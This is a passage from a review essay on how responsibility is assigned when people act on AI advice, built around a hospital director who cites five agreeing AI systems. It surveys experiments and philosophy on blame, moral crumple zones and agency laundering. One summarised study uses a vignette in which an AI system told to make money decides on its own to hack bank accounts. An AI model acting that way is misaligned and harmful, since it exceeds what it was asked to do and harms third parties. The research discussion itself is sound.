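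Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing a selfish choice made without advice, and 4.34 if the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, a modest reduction of about a fifth. The average was almost the same whether the advice came from an AI (4.33) or a human (4.35). The design may even exaggerate the reduction, since each evaluator judged ten cases in a row and could easily see that the advice was what varied.

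The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports a similar pattern in scenarios suggesting racially biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed, even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in these fields. Responsibility fell to about the same level as with a human adviser. The summary gives no sample size or effect size, so it supports the direction of Leib and colleagues' result but doesn't show how large the effect is.

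### Experiments that found no protection

In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy had about 2,800 Americans each read one version of a story and rate how much they blamed the judge in it. The judge gives a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison, and the driver then kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decides alone. In others an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both make a recommendation, which the judge either follows or overrides.

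Ozer and colleagues had predicted that following the algorithm would reduce blame, but it increased blame by 9 percent of the scale's length compared with a judge who decided alone. Overriding the algorithm increased blame by 6 percent. Respondents did blame the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. The increases were small, and in a second study with 1,423 new respondents they shrank and were no longer statistically significant. These results do not establish that using an algorithm increases the blame judges receive, but samples this large should have revealed a substantial protective effect, and there was no sign of one.

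Ozer and colleagues also asked respondents in the second study whether the judge should have relied more on personal judgment. Respondents who thought so assigned more blame, and the researchers estimate that this view accounts for about two-thirds of the effect of following the algorithm. The estimate is uncertain because the effect was not significant in that study. Still, it fits respondents' frequent comments that judges should use their own judgment because "they hold the office". A hospital director who tells reporters that five AI systems agreed could provoke the same complaint.

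Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, report that people held a human more responsible for a team's wrongdoing when the human's teammate was an AI system. Their four studies, with about 1,800 participants in total, described a two-member team processing loan applications at a bank. An audit finds that the team has done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, but nobody knows which member caused it. Participants divided the responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100, and the human's share was 7 to 14 points larger when the other member was an AI system than when it was a human colleague.

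In some of the studies, participants imagined being the human in the team, so their answers reflect their own sense of responsibility. When participants judged somebody else, the human's share of responsibility was between 9 and about 14 points higher with an AI partner than with a human one. For example, after a team falsified clients' financial information, the employee's share was about 65 with an AI partner and 51 with a human one. The increase was similar for a filing error that only caused overtime. Participants thought that the AI system had less freedom to decide how to act, and this perception statistically accounted for somewhat under half of the effect.

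Two interchangeable employees would each get about half the responsibility, so a share of 65 out of 100 for the employee means that people assign less responsibility to an AI system than they would to a colleague. These studies can't show whether the employee gets more blame than someone who had done the work alone, because no participants judged a person working alone. Participants still assigned the AI system about 35 points. Evaluators in the study by Leib and colleagues divided responsibility in a similar way and gave almost the same share, 36 points, to an AI adviser whose selfish advice was followed.

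### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the AI system did | Comparison | Effect on the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hiding Behind Machines* | Solved the puzzles instead of the human | Human's own work | 4.43 units more generosity (scale −40 to 40) |
| Leib and colleagues | Recommended a selfish choice | No advice | 1.07 points less punishment (scale 0 to 20) |
| MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy | Contributed to a biased decision | No AI system | Less responsibility |
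| Ozer and colleagues, first study | Recommended probation | No advice | More blame, by 9% of the scale |
| Ozer and colleagues, second study | Recommended probation | No advice | No significant change |
| Nyilasy and colleagues, observers only | Shared the work | Human colleague | 9 to 14 points more responsibility (scale 0 to 100) |

Part of the disagreement comes from using different comparisons. People can hold someone who worked with an AI system less responsible than someone who acted alone, but more responsible than someone who worked with a colleague. Leib and colleagues found both patterns, though only faintly. Evaluators punished followers of selfish AI advice less than people who had received no advice, but assigned them about two points more responsibility than followers of human advice.

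The conflict between Leib and colleagues and Ozer and colleagues is harder to explain, since both compared a person who followed AI advice with one who had none. Leib and colleagues used real money and Ozer and colleagues used an invented story, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the MIT scenarios were also invented and still produced a reduction in blame. The decision-maker's role may matter more. A participant in a money game has no duty to think independently, so selfish advice looks like an outside temptation. A judge does have that duty, and receiving a recommendation does not remove it. The MIT scenarios count against this explanation because they included courts, but the wrong there was racial bias, and observers may have taken the AI system's contribution as a sign that the judge was not personally prejudiced.

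Delegation also differs from advice. The participants in *Hiding Behind Machines* gave up control of the answer and could not have corrected the machine's mistake. The hospital director is a public official who kept the power to decide, so her closest counterpart is the judge. Citing a single AI system would therefore probably give her little or no protection from blame.

Rejecting advice can lead to more punishment, at least when the advice was to behave well. Leib and colleagues' evaluators spent 6.03 points on punishing people who made the selfish choice against an AI system's advice, 39 percent more than the 4.33 points they spent on people who made the same choice on an AI system's advice. In Ozer and colleagues' first study, by contrast, the judge's blame did not differ significantly between following the algorithm and overriding it. But respondents who trusted experts most blamed the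 overriding judge about a third more than those who trusted experts least. A convener who expects to face such people has a reason to make sure that the panel's answer matches her own before anyone else sees it.

None of these experiments quite tests the director's statement at the press conference, because the observers learned about the AI system from researchers, who had no reason to make excuses. Observers might react differently to a decision-maker who brings it up in her own defence. Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?* shows that the way people communicate a decision can matter. Participants in their experiment learned of an unfair division of money from either the person who had made it or a spokesperson. When it was possible to shift blame, those who heard it from a spokesperson punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily, apparently because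 of how the spokespersons delivered the message. The experiment involved only humans, but it suggests that presenting a bad decision through someone else can make the audience angrier.

Publishing the panel's reasons might not help her either. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies of harmful decisions made by AI systems. A simple explanation from the system did not change how much people blamed its user, but a plainly discriminatory one increased the blame. So if one of five published answers gave an objectionable reason for closing the unit, it could increase the blame on her by more than the other four could reduce it.

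### What experiments on human groups suggest

Experiments with human delegates and committees give some idea of how additional advisers might change these results. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) uses a basic game with four players and 20 points. The first player can give everyone five points, or give nine each to themselves and a second player and one each to the other two. In the main version, the first player can also hand the choice to the second, who gains as much as the first from the unfair division. One of the two remaining players may then give up one point to take up to seven points away from the others.

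First players who chose the unfair division themselves lost 4.27 points on average. If they delegated and the second player chose it, they lost only 1.31, and the second player lost 3.96. First players clearly understood this advantage, since 56 percent delegated when punishment was possible, compared with 17 percent when it was not. Over ten rounds of a repeated version, victims kept sparing first players who delegated, and first players delegated more and more often.

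Another version replaced the second player's decision with a computerised die that had a 40 percent chance of picking the unfair division. Delegating to the die reduced the first player's punishment by 36 percent, from 4.64 points to 2.98, compared with a 69 percent reduction for delegating to a person. Nobody can usefully punish a die, and the same is true of an AI system. If people want to punish someone and cannot punish the delegate, more of the punishment stays with the person who delegated.

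This may be why *Hiding Behind Machines* did not find that human delegates gave better protection than machines. Participants in that experiment could change only the delegator's pay, so they could not punish a human delegate instead. Where the public can also punish advisers, human advisers would probably protect the hospital director better than AI systems, which cannot be punished.

Delegating a decision can reduce blame even when the delegate has no real choice. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) reports a variant in which the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. First players who acted selfishly through this intermediary were still punished less than those who acted directly. The intermediary was punished more than when the first player chose, but not if the intermediary could only start a random draw. Observers apparently blamed the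 intermediary only when it appeared to make a choice. The protection a director gets from five chatbots' answers to a leading question could therefore depend on whether the chatbots appear to choose or merely to produce an output.

People spread punishment across the members of a unanimous committee. *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy, 2014) describes an experiment in which three voters decide in turn, by majority, whether to divide 30 points equally among six people or to take nine each and leave one each for the three who have no vote. One of the non-voters can then pay to punish the voters. When all three voters chose the unfair division, they lost 1.5, 1.85 and 0.86 points on average, in order of voting. The second voter, whose pivotal vote completed the majority, lost the most, and the third, who could no longer change the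 outcome, lost the least.

When the unfair division won, pivotal voters lost 2.12 points on average, and others who had voted for it while the result was still open lost 1.72. The three voters together lost between 4.0 and 4.3 points for every winning combination of votes. The non-voters seem to have had a fairly stable amount of punishment to hand out, and unanimity changed how they divided it. When the third voter settled a split vote, that voter alone lost about 2.4 points.

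This pattern would favour the director if the public regarded her and her five systems as a committee of six. But she was pivotal however many systems agreed, and the pivotal voter was punished the most. She also decided what the panel would consider. In *Pivotal Decision Maker, Agenda Power and Collective Responsibility Attribution*, Caputo and Duch (2024) added a stage to the voting game in which one member chose which of three possible divisions the group would vote on. They then found weaker support for the idea that blame follows the pivotal vote. If blame partly follows control of the agenda, the director has no other member to share that blame with.

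Being in a group can also make people more willing to cause harm. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered participants money to agree to the killing of mice. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member agreed. Significantly more people agreed in the groups, where each could suppose that somebody else would agree anyway. In an earlier version, *Organizations, Diffused Pivotality and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk and Szech report that participants were more likely to agree the less they felt that their own choice decided the outcome.

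These findings concern members' own behaviour and do not show that outsiders blamed group members less. They also apply only partly to an AI panel, because the director would have to stop seeing her own decision as pivotal. That might happen if she had promised beforehand to follow the panel's majority.

### Would a second or a fifth AI system change anything?

In one version of their study, Ozer and colleagues gave the judge two advisers who agreed, a probation officer and an algorithm. They had expected this to protect the judge from blame better than either adviser alone. But a judge who followed both received more blame than one who decided without advice, by 5.3 percent of the scale. The increase was 9 percent for following the algorithm alone, though the difference between the two increases was not significant. One of the two advisers was human, however, and agreement between two advisers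 is much less striking than agreement among five.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports that participants blamed a user less when the AI system had two parts. In one scenario, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system decides by itself to hack bank accounts. Participants' blame for the user averaged 49.7 out of 100. When the system was split into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, blame for the user fell to 28.2. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over the parts and leave less of it for the human.

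This is the most direct sign that additional AI components might dilute a human's blame, but it is weak evidence about panels. The components acted instead of advising, and they did different jobs instead of answering the same question. The two averages also come from separate samples recruited for different studies. Most importantly, the user had asked for something innocent. When the user had ordered the hacking, splitting the system in two did not significantly change the user's blame. The director knew what she was approving, so she is more like the user who gave the order.

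Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that an AI system told a person to hack bank accounts and the person did it. Blame for the person averaged about 87, the same as for a user who had ordered an AI system to do the hacking. They did not test a person who hacked accounts unprompted, so the instruction may have reduced blame a little, but clearly not by much.

A search found no 2025 or 2026 studies that vary the number of AI advisers and measure how much observers blame the person who followed their advice. The claim that agreement among AI systems protects a decision-maker from blame better than a single system's advice is therefore untested. Five matching answers may reduce blame by convincing observers that the decision was reasonable at the time, or increase it by looking like an elaborate way to avoid making a decision.

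A direct test would give separate groups of people the same account of the hospital closure and the injured patient, changing only the advice the director had followed:

- no advice
- a recommendation from one AI system
- the same recommendation from five AI systems
- a 3–2 majority of five AI systems for closure
- the same recommendation from five doctors

Comparing one AI system with five would measure the effect of the panel, and the split panel would show how much of that effect comes from unanimity. Participants should rate the director's blame on its own scale, because if they divided responsibility between her and the panel, her share would automatically fall whenever the panel's rose. Some participants should also play a corresponding game for money, in which they can pay to reduce a real decision-maker's earnings, since people's ratings do not always match their willingness to punish.

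The test would need a large sample. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people, where d is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Leib and colleagues' reduction corresponds to a d of about 0.19, and Ozer and colleagues' effects ranged from 0.16 to 0.28. With d at 0.2, each group needs 392 people, or about 2,000 for all five groups. If going from one system to five has only half that effect, each group needs 1,568.

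Two further variations would help explain any reduction in blame. Half the participants could read that the five systems tend to make the same mistakes. If blame then returned to the level for a single system, people had been treating the agreement as evidence that the director chose reasonably. The experiment could also vary whether a journalist reports that she consulted the panel or she cites it in her own defence. If people were lenient in the journalist's version but not the director's, consulting a panel would protect her only if she did not use it as an excuse.

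## Who is blamed instead?

Suppose the hospital director wrote the summary herself but had an analyst paste it into the five AI systems and turn their answers into a two-page report. After the patient's injury, the public could blame the director, the analyst, the companies that made the systems, the systems themselves or even the patient. The analyst is in an especially weak position because the analyst worked most closely with the systems and had no say in the decision.

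### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the public may hold the nearest human operator responsible, even though the operator had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system. Elish adds that this can happen by accident, without anyone looking for a culprit.

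One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of how much was left, so the operators had to infer the amount from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Managers had known for weeks that a pipe in the plant was causing trouble and had kept the reactor running. Newspapers still blamed the accident on human error, meaning the operators' error. A presidential commission described systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

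Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. The official French report named several causes, but American news outlets focused on the pilots.

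According to Elish, this happened because control had moved to the software while responsibility had stayed with the pilot. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. Elish considers an operator in this position more than a scapegoat because the rules leave nothing else to blame, even if nobody wants to blame the pilot.

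A long investigation can undo this. In May 2026, 17 years after the crash, a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for it, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said that nothing could be held against the pilots. Both companies said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026).

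In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and running it disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. But prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years' probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). She may have been watching a video at the time, so she may have been partly to blame. Elish objects that attention to the driver obscured others who had at least as much control.

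Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, not the technicians. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it, which is when the hospital director holds the press conference.

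### The analyst who ran the panel

Responsibility laundering, in which someone with a lot of control escapes blame, can happen in the same case as a moral crumple zone, in which someone with little control receives it. Suppose the director tells reporters that five systems agreed, and an internal review then gives the analyst a formal warning for failing to check the systems' answers.

The warning would help the director keep using the excuse that "five systems agreed." That excuse only works while people trust the systems, and the injury gives them a reason not to. If the analyst misused the systems, people can still trust them and accept the excuse. This is a prediction from Elish's argument, not a documented case.

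Whether the warning is unfair depends on what the analyst could have done. An analyst who noticed that the summary lacked the ambulance times and kept quiet deserves some blame, but one whose job was to paste and format, with no access to the ambulance data, does not. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives a similar example from disaster response, in which an operator is blamed for approving a triage category they could not check. In an example from *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a medical chatbot recommends an unsafe medicine, and the nurse who was supposed to catch the mistake is blamed.

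Using several systems could make the analyst look more careless. Suppose each of the five systems independently has a 20 percent chance of mentioning ambulance cover somewhere in its answer. The chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. So there would probably be a warning in the files, and the analyst would have to explain why it was missing from the two-page report. Five long answers are also harder to read closely than one.

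The analyst might even accept the blame. In the loan-processing studies by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants who imagined being the human in the team assigned themselves 7 to 10 more points of responsibility out of 100 when their partner was an AI system than when it was a colleague, although nothing in the story suggested that the mistake was theirs. The researchers tested whether this was because working with an AI system threatened participants' self-worth and found no sign that it was.

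People feel less responsible when they have no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, the last of which always ended in a crash. An AI system greyed out the responses it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with six options and others with four, two or one. Participants with one option felt less responsible than the rest, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. All the groups rated the developer's responsibility about the same, so the one-option group did not shift its responsibility to the developer.

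Participants could also reject every option, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices, which make an overseer look responsible without giving them any real control. An analyst who may "raise concerns" about the panel's answer, but cannot delay the decision or get the missing data, has a pseudo-choice. Newspaper readers might not realize, as the analyst would, how little control this gives.

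An organisation can also protect itself by playing down the AI system and emphasising the people around it. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Families of dead patients allege that its algorithm, nH Predict, denied necessary care and that the company knew 90 percent of its denials were wrong. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. It says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. Even if that is true, the reviewers may have lacked the time or authority to disagree with the algorithm, in which case the company's defence would make them a moral crumple zone.

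### When the AI system cannot be at fault

Some people blame the AI system itself, but no court can make it pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to that blame by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, each involving a single AI system. The cases concerned a kidnapping that criminals faked with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system (the deployer), the person who used it and the system itself. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

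Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check in both cases, 69 (36 percent) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. Participants blamed the system more often when the deployer had helped cause the harm. In the manuscript and data cases, nearly 40 percent of answers assigned it some fault, compared with 16 percent in the kidnapping case and 10 percent in the weight-loss case.

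When participants could no longer blame the AI system, they often shifted its share of the blame to the user or the victim. Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage and found it in 27 or 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the system, depending on the measure. Three participants who initially divided the fault in the manuscript case the same way show why the two figures are so far apart.

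| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, later | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, later | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, later | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant gave the AI system's whole share to the deployer. The second scaled up the other three parties' shares proportionally to total 100 percent. For example, the victim's 10 percent became 10/85, or about 12 percent. The third cut the deployer's share and raised the other two.

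The 73 percent figure counts both the second and the third participants. It rests on the view that the deployer should bear the system's share, much as an employer answers for an employee, so any substantial part that goes elsewhere counts as leakage. This happened in 71 of 97 answers. The 27 percent figure counts only the third participant, because it compares the new shares with the scaled-up ones. By that measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers. This total excludes two answers that had given the AI system all the fault, which left nothing to scale up. The wide range comes from different views of where the system's share ought to go, not from statistical noise.

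The lower figure is better evidence that people turn against the user or the victim, since the second participant never changed their relative blame. Even 27 percent may be too high. Everyone learned about the AI system's legal status between the two rounds, so no comparison group shows how often people change their answers when they simply repeat the task.

Leakage to the victim can cost them money where the law reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault. Under such a law, the third participant's answer would have cost a victim with a $100,000 loss another $15,000. But the researchers had written all four cases so that the victim was partly at fault, for instance by ignoring two emails that recommended backups. The hospital's patient did nothing comparable, and the experiment does not show that people would invent a fault for a blameless victim, such as by saying that she should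 have set off earlier.

In the hospital case, the deployers are the AI companies, and the user is the hospital, acting through the director and the analyst. Blame that leaks to the user would therefore fall on the people the director was trying to protect, including herself. She could still avoid blame personally if the public thinks of the user as whoever typed the question.

### Does a humanlike system make a better scapegoat?

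In 2020 Stanford Medical Center included only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians in the first round of Covid-19 vaccinations, although many residents were treating Covid patients. The list did include some administrators and people working from home. The hospital's leaders apologised and blamed a "very complex" algorithm. Some protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks", and others carried signs saying they did not trust "them".

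In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo used this and similar incidents to test whether people blame an AI system more if they think it has a mind. In the first of three studies, 180 participants rated each system's ability to plan, intend and feel, then divided responsibility among the system, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point on the seven-point mind scale, they assigned about 4 percentage points more to the AI system and 3 fewer to the company. The programmer's and the government's shares did not change significantly.

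The second study varied how humanlike the system seemed. Some participants read about an ordinary program, while others read about a tall 30-year-old called Tay who liked coffee and had a dog. This time they rated each party separately on a seven-point scale. Tay received about 0.7 points more blame than the ordinary program, but participants did not blame the company or anyone else significantly less. In the third study, participants again divided 100 percent of the blame among the parties. The company's share fell again, but the programmer's and the management team's did not.

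Making an AI system seem human appears to increase the blame people place on it, but there is little evidence that this reduces the blame placed on the company. The company's share fell only when the total was fixed at 100 percent. In the third study, the reduction in the company's blame barely reached significance in a one-sided test, which is more lenient than the usual two-sided test. The AI system received less blame than the humans throughout, even when it had a name and a hobby.

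Other experiments suggest that blame for an AI system does not depend mainly on whether people think it has a mind. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak correlation (about 0.1) between blaming the AI system and attributing mental abilities to AI systems, although they asked about the mental abilities of systems participants used in daily life, not the ones in the cases. Nyilasy and colleagues found that perceived freedom to act helped explain how people divided responsibility, but perceived mind did not. Carro and Lagnado used a bank-hacking scenario in which the system itself chose the harmful method, and participants blamed the system more than the user.

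The hospital's five systems chose no method and carried nothing out, so they should be less attractive targets for blame. The director's wording could make them slightly more attractive. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that phrases such as "the AI decided" subtly change who seems to be in control, and that companies could exploit this to evade blame. "Five systems agreed" might have a similar effect, because it sounds like five advisers considered the question and reached the same view. Nobody seems to have tested whether "agreed" attracts more blame to the systems than "produced the same output".

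Killoran and Park argue that even misdirected blame can be useful, because its form indicates what went wrong. If local people complain that they don't know how the computers reached their answer, the hospital has probably explained too little. If midwives complain that the systems overruled them, the hospital has probably given the panel too much authority. If people say that no computer should ever be involved in such a decision, they are objecting to a breach of shared norms. But the director has already told everybody that the systems were behind the closure, so complaints about the computers may partly repeat what she said.

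### Five vendors instead of one

There seem to be no experiments on how people divide blame among several companies whose systems gave the same answer. Research on single systems and mixed teams offers only indirect evidence about such cases.

Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, studied accidents in which a human and a machine each acted independently. People mainly blamed whichever had broken a norm, and in one study, blaming one reduced the blame on the other. If the hospital's five systems all gave sensible answers to an incomplete summary, none of the vendors did anything obviously wrong, and attention should turn to whoever prepared the summary. But if one system had invented a fall in births, its vendor would probably take most of the companies' share of the blame, leaving less for the other four.

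Agreement also gives every vendor a defence. Each can say that four competitors' systems recommended the same thing, so its own answer was not unusual and did not change the outcome. Each vendor's share of the blame may also be too small for anyone to pursue. A juror who would have given a single vendor 15 percent of the fault might give five vendors 3 percent each. But Joo's results show that people answer differently when the total is not fixed, so a public that judges each vendor separately could blame each of the five as much as it would have blamed one.

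In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants who read about misbehaving AI systems also found fault with the people using them, and one remarked, "I would have actually gone to another model". A panel protects the director from this criticism, because she can answer that she went to four others. The analyst cannot use this defence so easily, because an accusation of careless reading applies to five answers as much as to one.

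The director and the vendors would probably disagree about who made the decision. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024) found that the less a driver or soldier was involved in a harm, the more people shifted blame from them to others. The vendors therefore have reason to stress that the director decided, while she would benefit from emphasizing the panel's role. But both sides gain from blaming the analyst, because if the analyst used the systems badly, the vendors' products were sound and the director was right to trust them.

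## Must the convener own the outcome?

How the public divides blame for a harmful decision does not settle what the convener owes the people harmed. The hospital director could have wronged the injured patient by the way she answered for closing the maternity unit, even if her five systems did agree and closing it was the right decision.

### Agency laundering

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) compare this kind of evasion to money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with the takings of an honest business so that nobody can tell where the money came from. In their main example, a department chair has the authority to abolish a subject but does not want to face the colleagues who teach it. The chair appoints a committee of people known to want the subject gone and, when the subject's defenders complain, replies that the committee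 decided.

They give five conditions for agency laundering, and the director appears to meet all of them.

- The person is morally responsible for some area of decisions. Maternity services are part of the director's job.
- The person ensures that some other person, process or thing helps to cause what happens in that area. The director did this if the panel's answers influenced the closure.
- The person credits it, openly or by implication, with morally relevant qualities such as neutrality or reliability. The director called the systems "independent".
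- This obscures how far the person caused what happened. The director's statement leaves out that she chose the systems, wrote the summary and signed the closure.
- As a result, the person fails to account adequately for events in that area. The patient's family wants to know why the unit closed before the hospital had arranged more ambulances, and "five independent systems agreed" does not tell them.

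If the director had made up her mind before she asked the panel, it did not influence her. The condition about causes then seems to exclude her from the definition, even though she acted more cynically than a director who was influenced. Perhaps the panel still had an effect elsewhere, for example by persuading the hospital's board not to intervene. If it persuaded nobody, she was only lying about her reasons.

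Laundering differs from honest delegation in its failure to account. Rubel and colleagues imagine a second chair who also wants the subject gone and knows that any full committee would abolish it, but who hands over the decision out of a commitment to governing the department democratically. This chair has to explain only why the committee should decide, and can do so truthfully. The director could not use that defence, because the five AI systems, unlike members of a department deciding on its curriculum, are not entitled to a say in anything.

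Laundering is a separate wrong from the harm done, and the chair commits it even if abolishing the subject was a good idea. The chair deceives colleagues about how the decision was made. More seriously, the chair prevents them from asking for the real reasons, since they think only the use of a committee needs explaining. For Rubel and colleagues, being morally responsible for something means that others can properly ask for one's reasons, so laundering undermines responsibility itself. On this view, the director would have wronged the district's residents even if every patient had reached the next hospital safely.

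One of their real cases also involves a public body. Houston's school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model based on students' test scores, and dismissed teachers it judged ineffective on that basis. The district defended the model as a reliable measure of students' progress. But students' progress is not the same as their teacher's contribution to it, and the American Statistical Association pointed out in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such scores. The district therefore gave the dismissed teachers a faulty explanation of why they had lost their jobs. The director's explanation has the same defect, because how many systems recommended closure is a different matter from whether closure was safe.

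Citing a system is not always laundering. When a Wisconsin judge sentenced a man named Loomis, he mentioned the man's COMPAS risk score but also relied on conduct Loomis had admitted and on his record under earlier supervision. The state's supreme court accepted this but barred judges from using such scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the judge did not launder his agency, because he still had to give his own reasons. They concede that a judge might invent such reasons afterwards to fit the score. A director could do the same with a panel's answer.

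They leave open whether agency laundering must be deliberate, though they think their definition allows it to happen by accident. Responsibility laundering, by contrast, involves a purpose. A director who sincerely believed that five matching answers had settled the matter could therefore launder her agency without trying to escape responsibility.

### Blame, answerability and taking responsibility

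Owning an outcome could mean deserving blame for it, having to answer for it, or volunteering to deal with it. Much of the argument about conveners comes from treating these as the same thing.

In *The Moral of Moral Luck*, Wolf (2001) imagines two truck drivers who both neglected to get their brakes checked, which makes an accident ten percent more likely. A child runs in front of one truck and is killed, while the other driver gets home safely. Wolf thinks they deserve equal blame, because they were equally careless and only luck separated them. But if the driver who killed the child reflected that he was no worse than thousands of other negligent people, his attitude would be appalling, even though he would be right about his degree of fault.

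According to Wolf, he lacks a virtue that has no name. People who have it accept more responsibility for the effects of their actions than an impartial observer would assign. A parent with this virtue offers to pay for a vase their child broke, and the head of an agency offers to take the blame for harm its practices caused. If two directors closed units with equally poor ambulance cover and only one closure led to an injury, they would be equally blameworthy, but only one would have an injured patient to visit.

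In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011), the philosopher David Enoch distinguishes more sharply between being responsible and taking responsibility. He argues that people are responsible for their own actions whether they admit it or not, and that they cannot become responsible for something as remote as Thomas Jefferson's owning slaves, whatever they say. Between these extremes he places the actions of one's country and one's young children, and the uncontrolled consequences of one's own actions. In his view, people are not initially responsible for these things, but they can become so by taking responsibility, and they may have a moral duty to do so.

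Signing the closure was the director's own action, so if she says she takes responsibility for it, she is only admitting what was already true. An accident she could not have foreseen, such as a landslide on the road to the next hospital, would fall into Enoch's middle category.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that people can be required to answer even for accidents of that kind, whether or not they have taken responsibility for them. On his account, a person must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harms of that type. Answering means giving one's reasons to those with a right to ask, and sometimes apologising to or reassuring them. The person need not be at fault. A lorry driver who did everything right and still hit a child owes the parents an answer, though a short one may be enough.

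Kiener builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason remains when someone fails to act on it. If a parent had good reason to take the children to the beach today but couldn't, the parent now has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver was obliged to keep pedestrians safe, so after the accident he is obliged to do the next best thing, which includes facing the family. Most philosophers do not accept answerability without fault as a genuine kind of moral responsibility. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, which excludes the blameless driver's accident.

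This dispute matters less for conveners than for drivers. The closure reflected the director's judgment about which risks were acceptable, so she is answerable for it even on Shoemaker's view. The philosophers would disagree about the landslide. Kiener would say that the family could demand an explanation at once, while Enoch would say that the director might first have a duty to make herself responsible. The family would notice this difference only if the director refused.

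### Why the convener should answer

Part of the case for ownership is that the director had control. She chose the systems, wrote what they read and could have rejected what they recommended. Their answers had no effect on the unit until she accepted them. Even if the advice was so good that rejecting it would have been reckless, its quality was her reason for accepting it, and she can give people that reason. Her job also obliged her to protect the hospital's patients, so she meets both of Kiener's conditions.

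Another argument is that the systems cannot answer for the outcome. Rubel and colleagues point out that people might be impressed by an autopilot that brings a ship safely through a storm, but it would make no sense to respect or admire it, because it does not take part in relationships with them. Resentment would be equally misplaced if the ship sank. The patient's family could question all five systems, but none would owe them an answer or have any power to improve the ambulance service. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, worry that chatbots give people the experience of an understanding adviser when no human is straightforwardly answerable for the advice. They are writing about lonely people who each confide in a single chatbot, but consulting five at once would not make anyone answerable either.

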